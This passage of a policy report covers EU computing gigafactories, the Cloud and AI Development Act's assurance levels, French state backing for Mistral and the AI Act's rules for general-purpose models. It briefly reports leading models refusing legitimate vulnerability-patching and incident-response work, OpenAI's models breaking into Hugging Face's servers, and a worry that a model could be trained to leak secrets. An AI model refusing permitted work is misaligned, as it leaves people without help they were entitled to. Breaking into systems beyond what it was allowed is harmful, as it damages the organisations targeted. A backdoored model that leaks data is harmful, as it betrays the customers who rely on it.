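American companies will take part as suppliers. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that, following the EU's trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm so that the consortia can get chips. Bidders may buy hardware from Europe or from "likeminded countries".

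It is less clear whether an American lab could rent capacity. EuroHPC JU says the gigafactories will serve public and private users "resident" in participating countries, but its announcement does not settle whether an American lab's Irish subsidiary would count. The announcement also contains no nationality condition for consortium members. European start-ups saw early the risk that foreign companies would gain access. In March 2026 the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 start-ups, wrote to EuroHPC JU's governing board. Its letter, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), argued that the purpose of the sites was to make European businesses less dependent on foreign providers.

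Renting to American labs would probably make the gigafactories easier to finance, since few European developers can use tens of thousands of chips. But it would also use scarce European power and public guarantees to serve the companies the EU wants to depend on less.

### Faster permits for data centres

The gigafactories would supply only part of the computing Europe wants. In the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, the Commission aims to triple the EU's total data-centre capacity in five to seven years and to reach the capacity Europe needs by 2035. Blancato puts current capacity at 12 gigawatts and expected capacity at 32 to 60, so tripling it to 36 would be near the bottom of that range. The €300 billion estimate is about €12.5 billion for each of the 24 extra gigawatts. An AI site with its chips costs far more per gigawatt, so the estimate probably covers mainly buildings and ordinary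 servers.

Member states would designate "acceleration zones", much like Britain's AI Growth Zones. The authorities would carry out the environmental and planning work for a whole zone in advance and issue a single baseline permit. A developer would then need permits only for the specifics of its building. Officials would have to decide within 12 months of receiving a complete application. One office would guide the developer through the process, including the application for a grid connection.

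A permit does not guarantee a supply of electricity, as Nscale found in Loughton. The Commission leaves faster grid connections mostly to separate legislation, the European Grids Package. This proposal also provides no way to make European power as cheap as American power.

The zones would be open to foreign companies on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Blancato therefore warns that they could strengthen the American cloud companies, which already spend hundreds of billions on data centres and are best placed to use faster permits. Europe would then have more computing capacity, but the market shares that worried Draghi would not change.

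### The four assurance levels

The Commission would use public purchasing to change those shares. It proposes four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services, each of which includes the requirements of the levels below it. Public bodies would have to buy services that meet the level assigned to their work. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) give the criteria for the first three levels. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes the fourth.

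| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Provider, infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Staff, subcontractors and technical support in the EU too | Staff must also be EU citizens | As level 3 |
| Foreign control | Allowed, with one exception | Allowed if the provider can prevent foreign access, disruption and sanctions | Banned, unless the Commission has approved the country | Banned without exception |
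| Foreign software | No specific limit | Allowed with a full inventory, blocks on remote interference, code audits and a plan for replacing it | At least as strict as level 2 | Provider must control every software component |
| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | Certificate of at least "substantial" | Certificate of at least "substantial" | Certificate of "high" |
| Who checks | The provider itself | Independent auditor, yearly | Independent auditor, yearly | Independent auditor, yearly |

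The exception at level 1 concerns companies whose home country makes them report software flaws to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited those flaws. This seems aimed at China, which has had such a rule since 2021. A public body may also allow its data to leave the EU if it says so explicitly.

From level 2 upwards, a foreign company may not train its AI on data generated through use of the service. This would deprive an American lab of useful training data. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a critique by a European think tank and a law professor, points out that the ban does not clearly cover either the documents customers upload or training by the provider itself inside the EU.

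All four levels exclude hardware. A cloud could therefore reach level 4, and count as under "full" European control, while running entirely on Nvidia chips, whose export the US government controls. Without this exclusion, hardly any service would qualify.

Foreign companies could qualify for Level 3 if the Commission approved their home country as an "associated third country". The country would need adequate data protection, an open cloud market, and equal access for European providers to its public contracts. It must also have no measures that could force a company to disrupt its service or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States meets the data-protection condition at least in part, through its existing data agreement with the EU. It would struggle to meet the last two conditions as long as it uses export controls on AI. Open Future fears, however, that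 political pressure could influence the Commission's decision.

### Who would have to buy what

Within a year of the law taking effect, and every two years after that, member states would assess which public activities help preserve public order. The candidates include defence, policing, justice and border control, and critical sectors such as energy and health. These activities would need level 2, 3 or 4, and governments would have up to 12 months to move them to a suitable service. Other public activities would need only level 1.

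Open Future estimates that about 70 per cent of public-sector activity would stay at level 1. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts the share at level 4, the top level, at roughly 1 per cent. If the two estimates are comparable, a little under a third would fall at levels 2 and 3, and the choice between those two levels matters more to American suppliers than anything at level 4.

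A public body could ignore the required level if no recognised service met its needs, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. These exemptions protect ministries from being left without a service, but a ministry that likes its American supplier could also cite them to argue for keeping it.

The country where a provider has its main EU office would decide whether to recognise the provider's service, and that recognition would apply across the EU. For some of the largest American companies that country is Ireland, where they employ many people. Blancato worries that the companies will look for lenient states. However, other countries would have 60 days to object, and the Commission could settle any dispute.

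### One American model, offered in four ways

If the closed model that the ministry uses to answer citizens' letters comes from an American lab, the result depends on who runs the model and where, because the levels apply to cloud services and not to models as such.

| Arrangement | Level it could plausibly reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company runs it in Frankfurt | 1 | The parent company has to obey American orders |
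| An American company's "sovereign cloud" runs it with EU staff | 1, perhaps 2 | The auditor must accept that the owner cannot interrupt the service |
| A European operator forwards each letter to the lab | 1, perhaps 2 | The lab is a subcontractor, and Washington can order it to stop |
| A European operator runs the model on its own machines | 2, perhaps 3 | The lab would have to hand over its weights |

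If the ministry's work does not involve public order, the first arrangement is enough, and the ministry can keep its American cloud. Blancato expects the American cloud companies to qualify for level 1 as they are, and for level 2 through partnerships in which a European company holds the majority. Bleu and S3NS in France are partnerships of this kind.

An interior ministry would need at least level 2. A European operator such as Bleu could satisfy the ownership test, but it would also be responsible for its subcontractors' compliance. The annex counts a company as a subcontractor if it has a direct contract with the provider and helps to deliver the service. A lab that answers the letters on its own servers clearly helps to deliver the service. The lab would need to be established in the EU, have its equipment and staff there, and show that its home government could not interrupt the service.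 No American lab can honestly promise that its government could not do so, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew two models nine days after the Commission presented the package. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* makes this connection.

If the lab instead licensed its weights to the operator, it would look more like an ordinary software supplier, and level 2 allows foreign software with safeguards. Even level 3 might then be possible. But the Commission borrowed its definition of software from a cybersecurity law for digital products, and an auditor would have to decide whether a file of model weights fits it. Labs also guard their weights and would be reluctant to hand them to an operator they do not control.

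The safeguard most useful to the ministry may be a replacement plan. From level 2, a provider that relies on foreign software for security-relevant functions needs a written plan for replacing it if the supplier fails or a foreign government imposes restrictions. If auditors applied this rule to models, the operator would have to keep a second model ready, and the assistant could keep answering letters after an American order restricted the first. The ministry would have this protection even before Europe produced a model as good as the American one.

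### Support and opposition

European companies broadly like the proposal but want different things from it. The European Data Centre Association, which represents operators, called it an important step and asked for public funding to go with it (EUDCA). Its members can profit from new data centres whoever rents them. European cloud providers compete directly with the American companies, and their trade association CISPE has complained of a loophole in the rules. Open Future similarly argues that level 2 leaves room for American "sovereign clouds" and that the whole framework is "likely to preserve the status quo".

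American providers have the opposite complaint. The European Parliament's research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) finds that critics of the proposal are mostly from outside the EU and regard it as discriminatory. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, subtitled its October paper *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work* (2026) "Expanding capacity, preserving choice". American cloud companies have little reason to oppose faster permits but a good deal to lose from levels 3 and 4. The labs are less exposed because they can offer a model through a European host if a contract is worth it.

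Member states are also divided. France wants an explicit preference for European suppliers, while Germany wants a more open approach. Blancato says the Commission left out a "Buy European" rule to avoid American retaliation. According to the Parliament's briefing, Washington had already been pressing the EU to weaken its digital regulation in general.

The proposal is still some way from becoming law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have to agree on the text, and either can amend it (European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*). Members of Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November 2026 (Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA*, 2026). They want the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry compete abroad (Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*,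 2026). A week later, Parliament's researchers still listed the proposal as legislation in progress. If the law took effect in 2027, governments would finish their first assessments in 2028, and some ministries would not have to change supplier before 2029.

### Would buying European help European developers?

The case for public purchasing is that subsidies alone have not worked well. The first Chips Act, in 2022, paid for factories without creating customers for them, and Europe's share of chip production has stayed at 8 to 10 per cent. A start-up that sells to a ministry gets revenue it can borrow against and feedback from daily users.

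A single set of levels would also help small providers. A French cloud company may now have to meet different sovereignty criteria in each country where it bids. Under the proposal, it could be recognized once and sell to public bodies in all 27 member states. Small companies at level 1 would not need an authority's approval. This could benefit European firms without making ministries pay more.

However, the benefits would go mainly to cloud operators. A European operator can reach level 2 while selling an American model, and has good reason to do so if customers prefer that model. European AI developers such as France's Mistral would gain a clear advantage only at the higher levels, where public bodies offer the fewest contracts.

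Two other provisions are meant to help developers more directly, but both are weak. Public bodies buying innovative cloud or AI services would have to give bidders some credit for using European technology, but could not make this the deciding factor. Member states would also aim to award a quarter of their cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized companies. The EU usually defines these as having fewer than 250 employees, so a developer that grew large enough to compete with OpenAI would no longer count towards the target.

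Ministries that have to switch suppliers would bear the costs of transferring data, rebuilding software that depends on one supplier's tools and retraining staff, often while paying for both the old and new systems. The Commission's quality-control body thought these costs were significant enough to ask that the main summary of costs and benefits include them (Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026)). Providers would pay for their annual audits and probably pass the expense on to customers.

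Delay is also a risk. A hospital that wants an AI assistant may have to wait for its government's risk assessment and then for a recognised service, even though the Apply AI Strategy encourages it to adopt AI quickly. Recognition alone could take four months, even without objections. If officials use the exemptions generously, the delay will be short, but European suppliers will get fewer contracts.

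The rules would probably raise costs for a minority of public bodies and do little for developers of frontier models. The extra cost is easier to justify for a police database or a power grid, where a foreign shutdown would do serious damage, than as a way of financing European AI. The gigafactories could do more for developers, who most obviously lack affordable computing, but that depends on how much of the publicly purchased computing time the EU gives to a few teams training large models. The draft law would let the Commission name "frontier AI priority projects" and support giving them computing resources. Spreading the time evenly among thousands of start-ups would please more people, but no start-up could train a frontier model with its share.

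## France and Mistral: public backing for a domestic developer

Unlike Britain and the UAE, France has a developer of large general-purpose models that its own government can tax, regulate, buy from and partly own. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 (Nolan, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, 2026). A French ministry that uses Mistral's models need not fear that the US government will order the developer to withdraw them. It is less clear what the French state can get Mistral to do, because the company has foreign shareholders, uses American chips and sells to customers in many countries.

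### What France wants

President Emmanuel Macron launched France's first AI strategy in 2018 with €1.5 billion, mainly for research and training. Later phases focused more on the use of AI in companies and public services. The emphasis moved to computing in February 2025, when Macron hosted an international AI summit in Paris and announced €109 billion of planned investment in France, nearly all of it private and much of it foreign. The UAE alone promised €30 billion to €50 billion for a data-centre campus.

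France can attract such projects because it produces more electricity than it uses, most of it in nuclear plants. The government offered builders 35 sites with quicker permits and grid connections. Foreign companies can build on those sites without Mistral. France needs Mistral for two other goals: having its own AI developer and having AI services that no foreign government can switch off.

### How the state supports Mistral

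| Form of support | What France or the EU has done | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has invested since 2023 and did so again in September 2026 | Not its own share |
| EU money | The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up, co-led the September 2026 round | Fund of about €5 billion; its share of the round is not public |
| Loans | Bpifrance joined six other banks in March 2026 to finance a data centre south of Paris | $830 million in total |
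| Defence | A framework agreement, announced in January 2026, opens Mistral's models to the armed forces and related research bodies | None |
| Civil service | The state employment agency became a partner in February 2025; France and Germany signed a letter of intent with Mistral and the software company SAP that November | None |
| Sites and power | Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX plan a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris, due to open in 2028 | €8.5 billion for the first phase |

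Macron has also promoted the company himself. Before the 2025 summit, he told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. In June 2026, Mistral joined the much larger American labs at a lunch on AI during the G7 summit in France, according to Europe Sun's *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders*. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) suggests that the role of national standard-bearer is too big for such a young company. Macron's term ends in May 2027, and his successor may be less committed to Mistral.

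The defence agreement is probably the most valuable item for both sides, although its price is secret. The armed forces get models they can run on French-controlled machines, and Mistral gets a reference that helps it sell to other cautious customers. The campus is by far the largest item, but MGX and Nvidia are partners in it, so, like Stargate UAE, it is not a purely national project.

### The commercial plan

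In its September round, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, with the South Korean electronics group Samsung as lead investor, according to the company's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. A year earlier it had raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, as Stanciuc reports in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026).

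According to 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026), Mistral had raised a total of about €3.7 billion by July 2026. The September round brings that to €6.7 billion, or about $7.7 billion. Anthropic has agreed to pay a single supplier, Nscale, almost that much each year for six years.

Mistral cannot outspend the American labs, so it sells models that a bank or a ministry can run on its own machines and retrain on its own documents, keeping both the data and the resulting model. The American labs mostly refuse to sell models on these terms. Mistral also sends engineers to help, rents out computing power, and sells a chatbot and coding tools. It counts more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC, and aims to list on the stock market.

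Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $400 million, about twenty times the level a year earlier. He expected it to exceed €1 billion by the end of 2026. Mistral published no revenue figure when it raised money in September, so it is unclear whether he was right.

Mistral is also building data centres, which few developers of its size do. Besides the site south of Paris, it is investing €1.2 billion in a data centre in Sweden, where power is cheap. Owning the hardware lets Mistral promise customers that they can use its models without going through an American cloud company, but it also ties up a lot of borrowed money in chips that age quickly.

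### How far behind its best model is

Mistral's best model is Large 4, which it released as a preview on 6 October 2026 and as open weights on 29 October. It has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own data centres. OpenAI had considered renting twice as many chips for the first phase of Stargate UK.

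The testing company Artificial Analysis combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one Intelligence Index. Mistral's Large 4 scores 26 (Maier, *Le Chonk on the Scales*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62 in November, second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The gap is at least 36 points. Large 4 and Astra would be far apart on any scale, but the index is not proportional, so the scores do not mean that Large 4 is 42 per cent as good.

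Chinese open-weight models are also ahead of Mistral's. The October preview scored 38 on an older, easier version of the index, which made it the best model from outside the United States and China but put it behind open models from four Chinese developers (Downing, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, 2026). The score later fell to 26 because the tests were harder, even though Mistral had improved the model in between. After Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index so that 60 per cent of it uses private questions or answers, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Open models may have looked closer before partly because developers could practise on the public tests.

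Large 4 does better in coding. Mistral reports that the model scored 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, one point above the best Chinese open model. Nolan reports 60.9 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

Mistral's vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, also told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart shows it at 51 per cent, behind DeepSeek at 57 and Xiaomi at 56. Large 4 beat every other model on one part of that test, which involved reproducing and then patching a real flaw. Maier explains that leading closed models scored near zero on that part because they refused the task. A security team may still prefer a weaker model that does the work. When OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the job,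 and then switched to an open Chinese model.

Mensch said on French radio on 8 October that Mistral was only months from catching the American companies, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). The test results make that hard to believe, especially since OpenAI's best score rose by five points in the following weeks. But Large 4 is a good result for fewer than 4,000 chips, and with more chips Mistral could probably narrow the gap with the Chinese developers.

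### Where the company's interests differ from the state's

Mistral became popular by publishing its models' weights, but in February 2024 it released Mistral Large, its strongest model at the time, only as a closed service. It also announced that Microsoft would sell the model through its Azure cloud. Microsoft invested only €15 million in Mistral, and Britain's competition authority decided that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. Mistral wanted Microsoft's customers and computing power. The deal made an American cloud the first major sales channel for France's AI champion, although the French government wanted to depend less on American clouds.

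Mistral has since moved back towards open weights. Anyone may download Large 4, change it and use it commercially, but a company needs to buy a licence to offer it to others as a service. A ministry can therefore run the model for itself without Mistral's permission, but a French cloud company that wants to serve a hundred town halls has to pay Mistral, although France would gain from having many hosts. The restriction is understandable, because without it a large cloud company could take the model and undercut Mistral, which paid to train it. France has announced no condition that would oblige Mistral to publish its next model.

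Stanciuc emphasises that industrial manufacturers led the last two rounds. The other investors are more American and include the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, funds managed by BlackRock, and Nvidia. New investors who put €3 billion into a company worth more than €21 billion get at most 14 per cent of it between them, so Samsung did not buy control. France can also block foreign takeovers of sensitive technology companies, including AI companies, but it has no similar power to make shareholders accept lower profits for the sake of French policy.

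The dependence on Nvidia is more serious. Nvidia supplies the chips, owns shares in Mistral and is a partner in the planned campus. If the US government refused export licences, Mistral and its customers could keep using the chips and model weights they already have, but Mistral could not train a much larger successor. Having a French developer would therefore protect France from a cutoff in chip sales for only a few years.

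Mistral also needs to sell abroad, because France alone cannot pay for frontier research. It works in 20 countries and has a partnership with HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. Foreign income helps finance models France can use, but it also means Mistral's management has to weigh French wishes against those of customers who may one day spend more.

### The 2023 campaign for lighter rules

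France began promoting Mistral's interests in Brussels when the company was seven months old. The Commission's original draft of the AI Act regulated uses of AI according to their risk. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, which the final law calls general-purpose AI models. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for those developers.

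They argued that the danger comes from how people use a model, so the law should regulate applications. They also argued that untested rules would burden European developers just as those developers were trying to catch up. They proposed that developers instead publish "model cards" describing what a model can do and where it fails, and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mensch made much the same case in public, comparing a model to a programming language that can serve any purpose.

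One weakness of the comparison is that a small company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model cannot see how the developer trained it and often cannot fix its faults. If the rules cover only applications, that company is responsible for faults it did not cause. Far more European firms build on models than train them, so it is doubtful that the French position was the pro-business one.

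The compromise of December 2023 imposed binding duties on all general-purpose models over France's objections, with stricter duties for models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. It also gave France some of what it wanted, exempting open-weight models below that threshold from some of the paperwork and keeping codes of practice as a way to show compliance. Within days, Macron complained that Europe was going to regulate things it would no longer produce. France nevertheless voted for the law in February 2024.

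The models Mistral had published by then were far below the threshold, but Large 4 probably is not. An Nvidia chip of the type Mistral used can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 3,800 of them running at a third of full speed for 60 days would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ calculations.

Two facts later made the campaign look worse. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and owned shares in it while he argued for lighter rules. He denied a conflict of interest. Mistral also announced the Microsoft deal 24 days after the member states had approved the Act. Members of the European Parliament who had heard that strict rules would hand the market to American companies understandably felt misled. Mistral could answer that its small size, which it had cited all along, was why it needed Microsoft.

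Mensch asked for more time again in July 2025, when he and more than 40 other European executives called for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, including those for general-purpose models. A few days later, Mistral said it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models. In November 2025, France and Germany backed a one-year delay of the rules for high-risk uses, a narrower request than the executives'.

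### Aleph Alpha's different path

In 2023, Germany had its own AI company to protect, Aleph Alpha, which was founded in Heidelberg in 2019 and trained language models that it sold to authorities and industry. That November, it announced more than $500 million from backers including Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Much of the money was research funding and orders.

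Within a year, Aleph Alpha had stopped competing with the largest general models and was selling software that helps organisations run any developer's AI models. It lacked the money and computing power to keep up, and no rule had forced the change. Germany had therefore used political capital on exempting a developer that soon stopped competing.

On 16 September 2026 Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement with the Canadian developer Cohere that reportedly values the combined company at $20 billion (Deutscher, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, 2026). The combined company is to have headquarters in Berlin and Toronto and sell to businesses, public authorities and regulated industries (Retail-News, *Transatlantische KI*, 2026). The Schwarz Group had planned to provide €500 million in April, and a group with Canadian government support may provide $3 billion (ServerNews,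 *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии*, 2026). In late October the Schwarz Group confirmed a large investment in Cohere (Rhein-Zeitung, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026).

Cohere (2026) calls the result a "transatlantic sovereign AI solution" and promises governance safeguards and investment in both countries. Germany gives up a purely national developer for part of a bigger one. The American government cannot directly order that company to act, but the company is partly subject to Canadian decisions. The German government has also turned to Mistral, through the agreement with SAP.

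### Should one company get the support?

Supporters of a single champion first point to the cost of training. At $40 billion a gigawatt, even the 10-megawatt cluster that Mistral used for Large 4 would cost about €350 million. If Europe had divided the September round equally among ten developers, none could have bought such a cluster. Supporters also argue that capable engineers prefer to work where there are chips and colleagues, and that ministries want a supplier that will still exist in five years.

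Customers seem to share that last concern. Stock says that "business continuity" has been the main request from banks, manufacturers and hospitals since the American order of June 2026 cut off access to two Anthropic models for nearly three weeks. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable.

One objection to public backing for Mistral is the risk of relying on a single firm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*, notes that critics elsewhere in the EU consider one national champion a weak basis for a continental strategy. Mistral could invest badly in data centres, lose its founders or be sold. Its published weights would still be available, but they would soon be out of date.

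A favoured company also has less reason to keep its prices low or its products good. According to tests Nolan cites, Large 4 cost more than four times as much per task, before its final improvements, as open models of similar ability. Ministries that feel obliged to buy French would pay that difference, and a rival French start-up would struggle to be considered. In Mistral's defence, it still has to win private customers, and investors have put up most of its money. That defence is fair as long as public contracts remain a small part of its sales. Outsiders cannot check whether they do, because the state does not publish the contracts' value.

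The 2023 AI Act negotiations are the best evidence of regulatory capture. American developers also lobbied in Brussels that year, but Mistral had a president who treated its success as a national cause and a former minister among its shareholders. A government that owns shares in a developer, benefits from its prestige and votes on the rules it must follow will find it hard to distinguish the public interest from the company's.

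The value of France's spending is also open to question, because Mistral's models are far behind the frontier. A ministry can download a stronger Chinese model for free, and nobody can cut off its access to that model either. Stock replies that China may restrict future models and that someone could train a model to leak a customer's secrets. He gives no example of such a leak, but an army has good reason to guard against one anyway. For a tax office that sorts letters, a stronger, cheaper Chinese model running on its own machines may be good enough.

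Public support for Mistral is therefore easiest to defend as payment for a trusted fallback and for a team that knows how to train the next model. That would justify defence contracts and a share of public computing, in return for a commitment to keep publishing model weights, but not asking every school and hospital to use Mistral or loosening the rules for the whole industry.

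## The EU AI Act and the timing of model releases in Europe

The rules for general-purpose models that France tried to soften in 2023 began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. They give the EU some influence over foreign developers without requiring it to build or buy anything. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the key provision, which covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. American companies have warned that such rules delay new products in Europe. Several have been delayed there, but the companies mostly cited other laws or gave no legal reason.

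### What the Act requires

The provider of any general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of publishers to opt out of text and data mining;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

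Open-weight developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can estimate its total from its chips and training time, as in the calculation for Mistral's Large 4, or from the design of the model:

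$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here C is the number of calculations, N is the number of parameters the model uses at a time, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters at a time, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 34 trillion tokens.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous. Some flexibility is necessary because computing power is a crude measure of danger. The research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025, so the threshold no longer covers only the few most capable models.

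Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models and the machines they run on.

These rules require a developer to have its documents and tests ready before a release, which may take time. The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model, or an official's approval of the documents and tests.

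### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The law postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Companies that build high-risk AI into regulated products have until August 2028 to comply.

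The reported delay to the AI Act applied to these rules. It did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

For large developers, the amendments mainly added supervision. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the model behind it. Otherwise, OpenAI might have dealt with up to 27 national authorities. National authorities keep some sensitive areas, including police, border control and banking. For the products it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, impose fines and make a company's promises binding.

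The amendments also ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company whose general image generator could foreseeably produce such material must have adequate safeguards before offering it in the EU. This requirement could delay an image generator's release, though the ban only took effect in December 2026.

### How the developers lobbied

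OpenAI was lobbying well before Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for model developers. In a paper sent to officials and dated September 2022, it argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers could use it for high-risk purposes. TIME obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and published it the month of the vote. Other documents, obtained by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, showed that Google and Microsoft had also wanted the duties to fall mainly on the companies that apply a model.

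OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation of powerful AI at the time. In May 2023 he said that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. Parliament's text did not classify general-purpose models as high-risk, which was part of what OpenAI wanted. Larger companies and several governments had asked for the same thing, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for the outcome.

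Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl calculated in 2025 that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, a third more than two years earlier. They added up the spending that lobbyists declare in the EU's transparency register. Meta spent the most, at €10 million. These sums cover lobbying on every digital law, so they can't be used to work out what any company spent on the AI Act.

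Lobbying continued while the Omnibus was under discussion. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory accused the Commission of having "teamed up with the tech industry" to deregulate (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*). The postponement of the high-risk rules gives that complaint some support, but developers got no delay to the model rules, which affect them most directly.

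### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify which tests are good enough. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts led its drafting from autumn 2024, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners.

Model developers had separate workshops with the experts. The Commission could reasonably defend this, because the developers knew what was technically possible and would have to carry out the measures. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that the workshops gave the regulated companies better access than anyone else had. During the drafting, large-scale discrimination moved from the list of risks that developers must always assess to a list of risks to consider. Developers had pressed for a shorter mandatory list, though some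 safety researchers also wanted to focus on catastrophic risks.

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and only three weeks before the duties began to apply, so developers' complaints of uncertainty that summer were reasonable.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories agree to check these models for four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They give the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. They also promise to report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

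### Who signed, and why

| Company | What it signed | Reason it gave in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The whole Code | Signing would help bring capable and secure AI to Europeans; Europe should now simplify its rules |
| Anthropic | The whole Code | The Code supports transparency, safety and accountability, which the company already favoured |
| Google | The whole Code | It hoped the Code would promote access to AI tools, but feared slower approvals, exposure of trade secrets and departures from copyright law |
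| xAI | The safety and security chapter | It supports AI safety but considers the copyright provisions "over-reach" and other parts harmful to innovation |
| Meta | Nothing | The Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already published their own safety frameworks and test results for major models, so they could meet much of the safety chapter by continuing what they were doing. OpenAI announced its signature together with the European launch of OpenAI for Countries, and looking cooperative helps a company that hopes to sell to ministries. Google signed even though in February one of its senior executives had called the draft a step in the wrong direction.

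Meta's position was different at the time because it published the weights of its main models. A developer cannot easily monitor or withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Meta was also defending its use of copyrighted books in American courts, which may have made it wary of new promises about copyright. Meta did not give either reason.

Meta, which refused to sign the code of practice, still has to show in some other way that it complies with the law, and so does xAI for the chapters it left out. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission has promised to place more trust in signatories and to ask non-signatories for more information. Whether Meta regrets its choice will depend largely on how burdensome those requests are.

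### The Commission's enforcement powers

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, could exceed €9 billion.

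The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and reserves its formal powers for when these fail, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* on its AI Act website. A developer can also offer commitments during an investigation, which the Commission can make binding and accept in place of further action.

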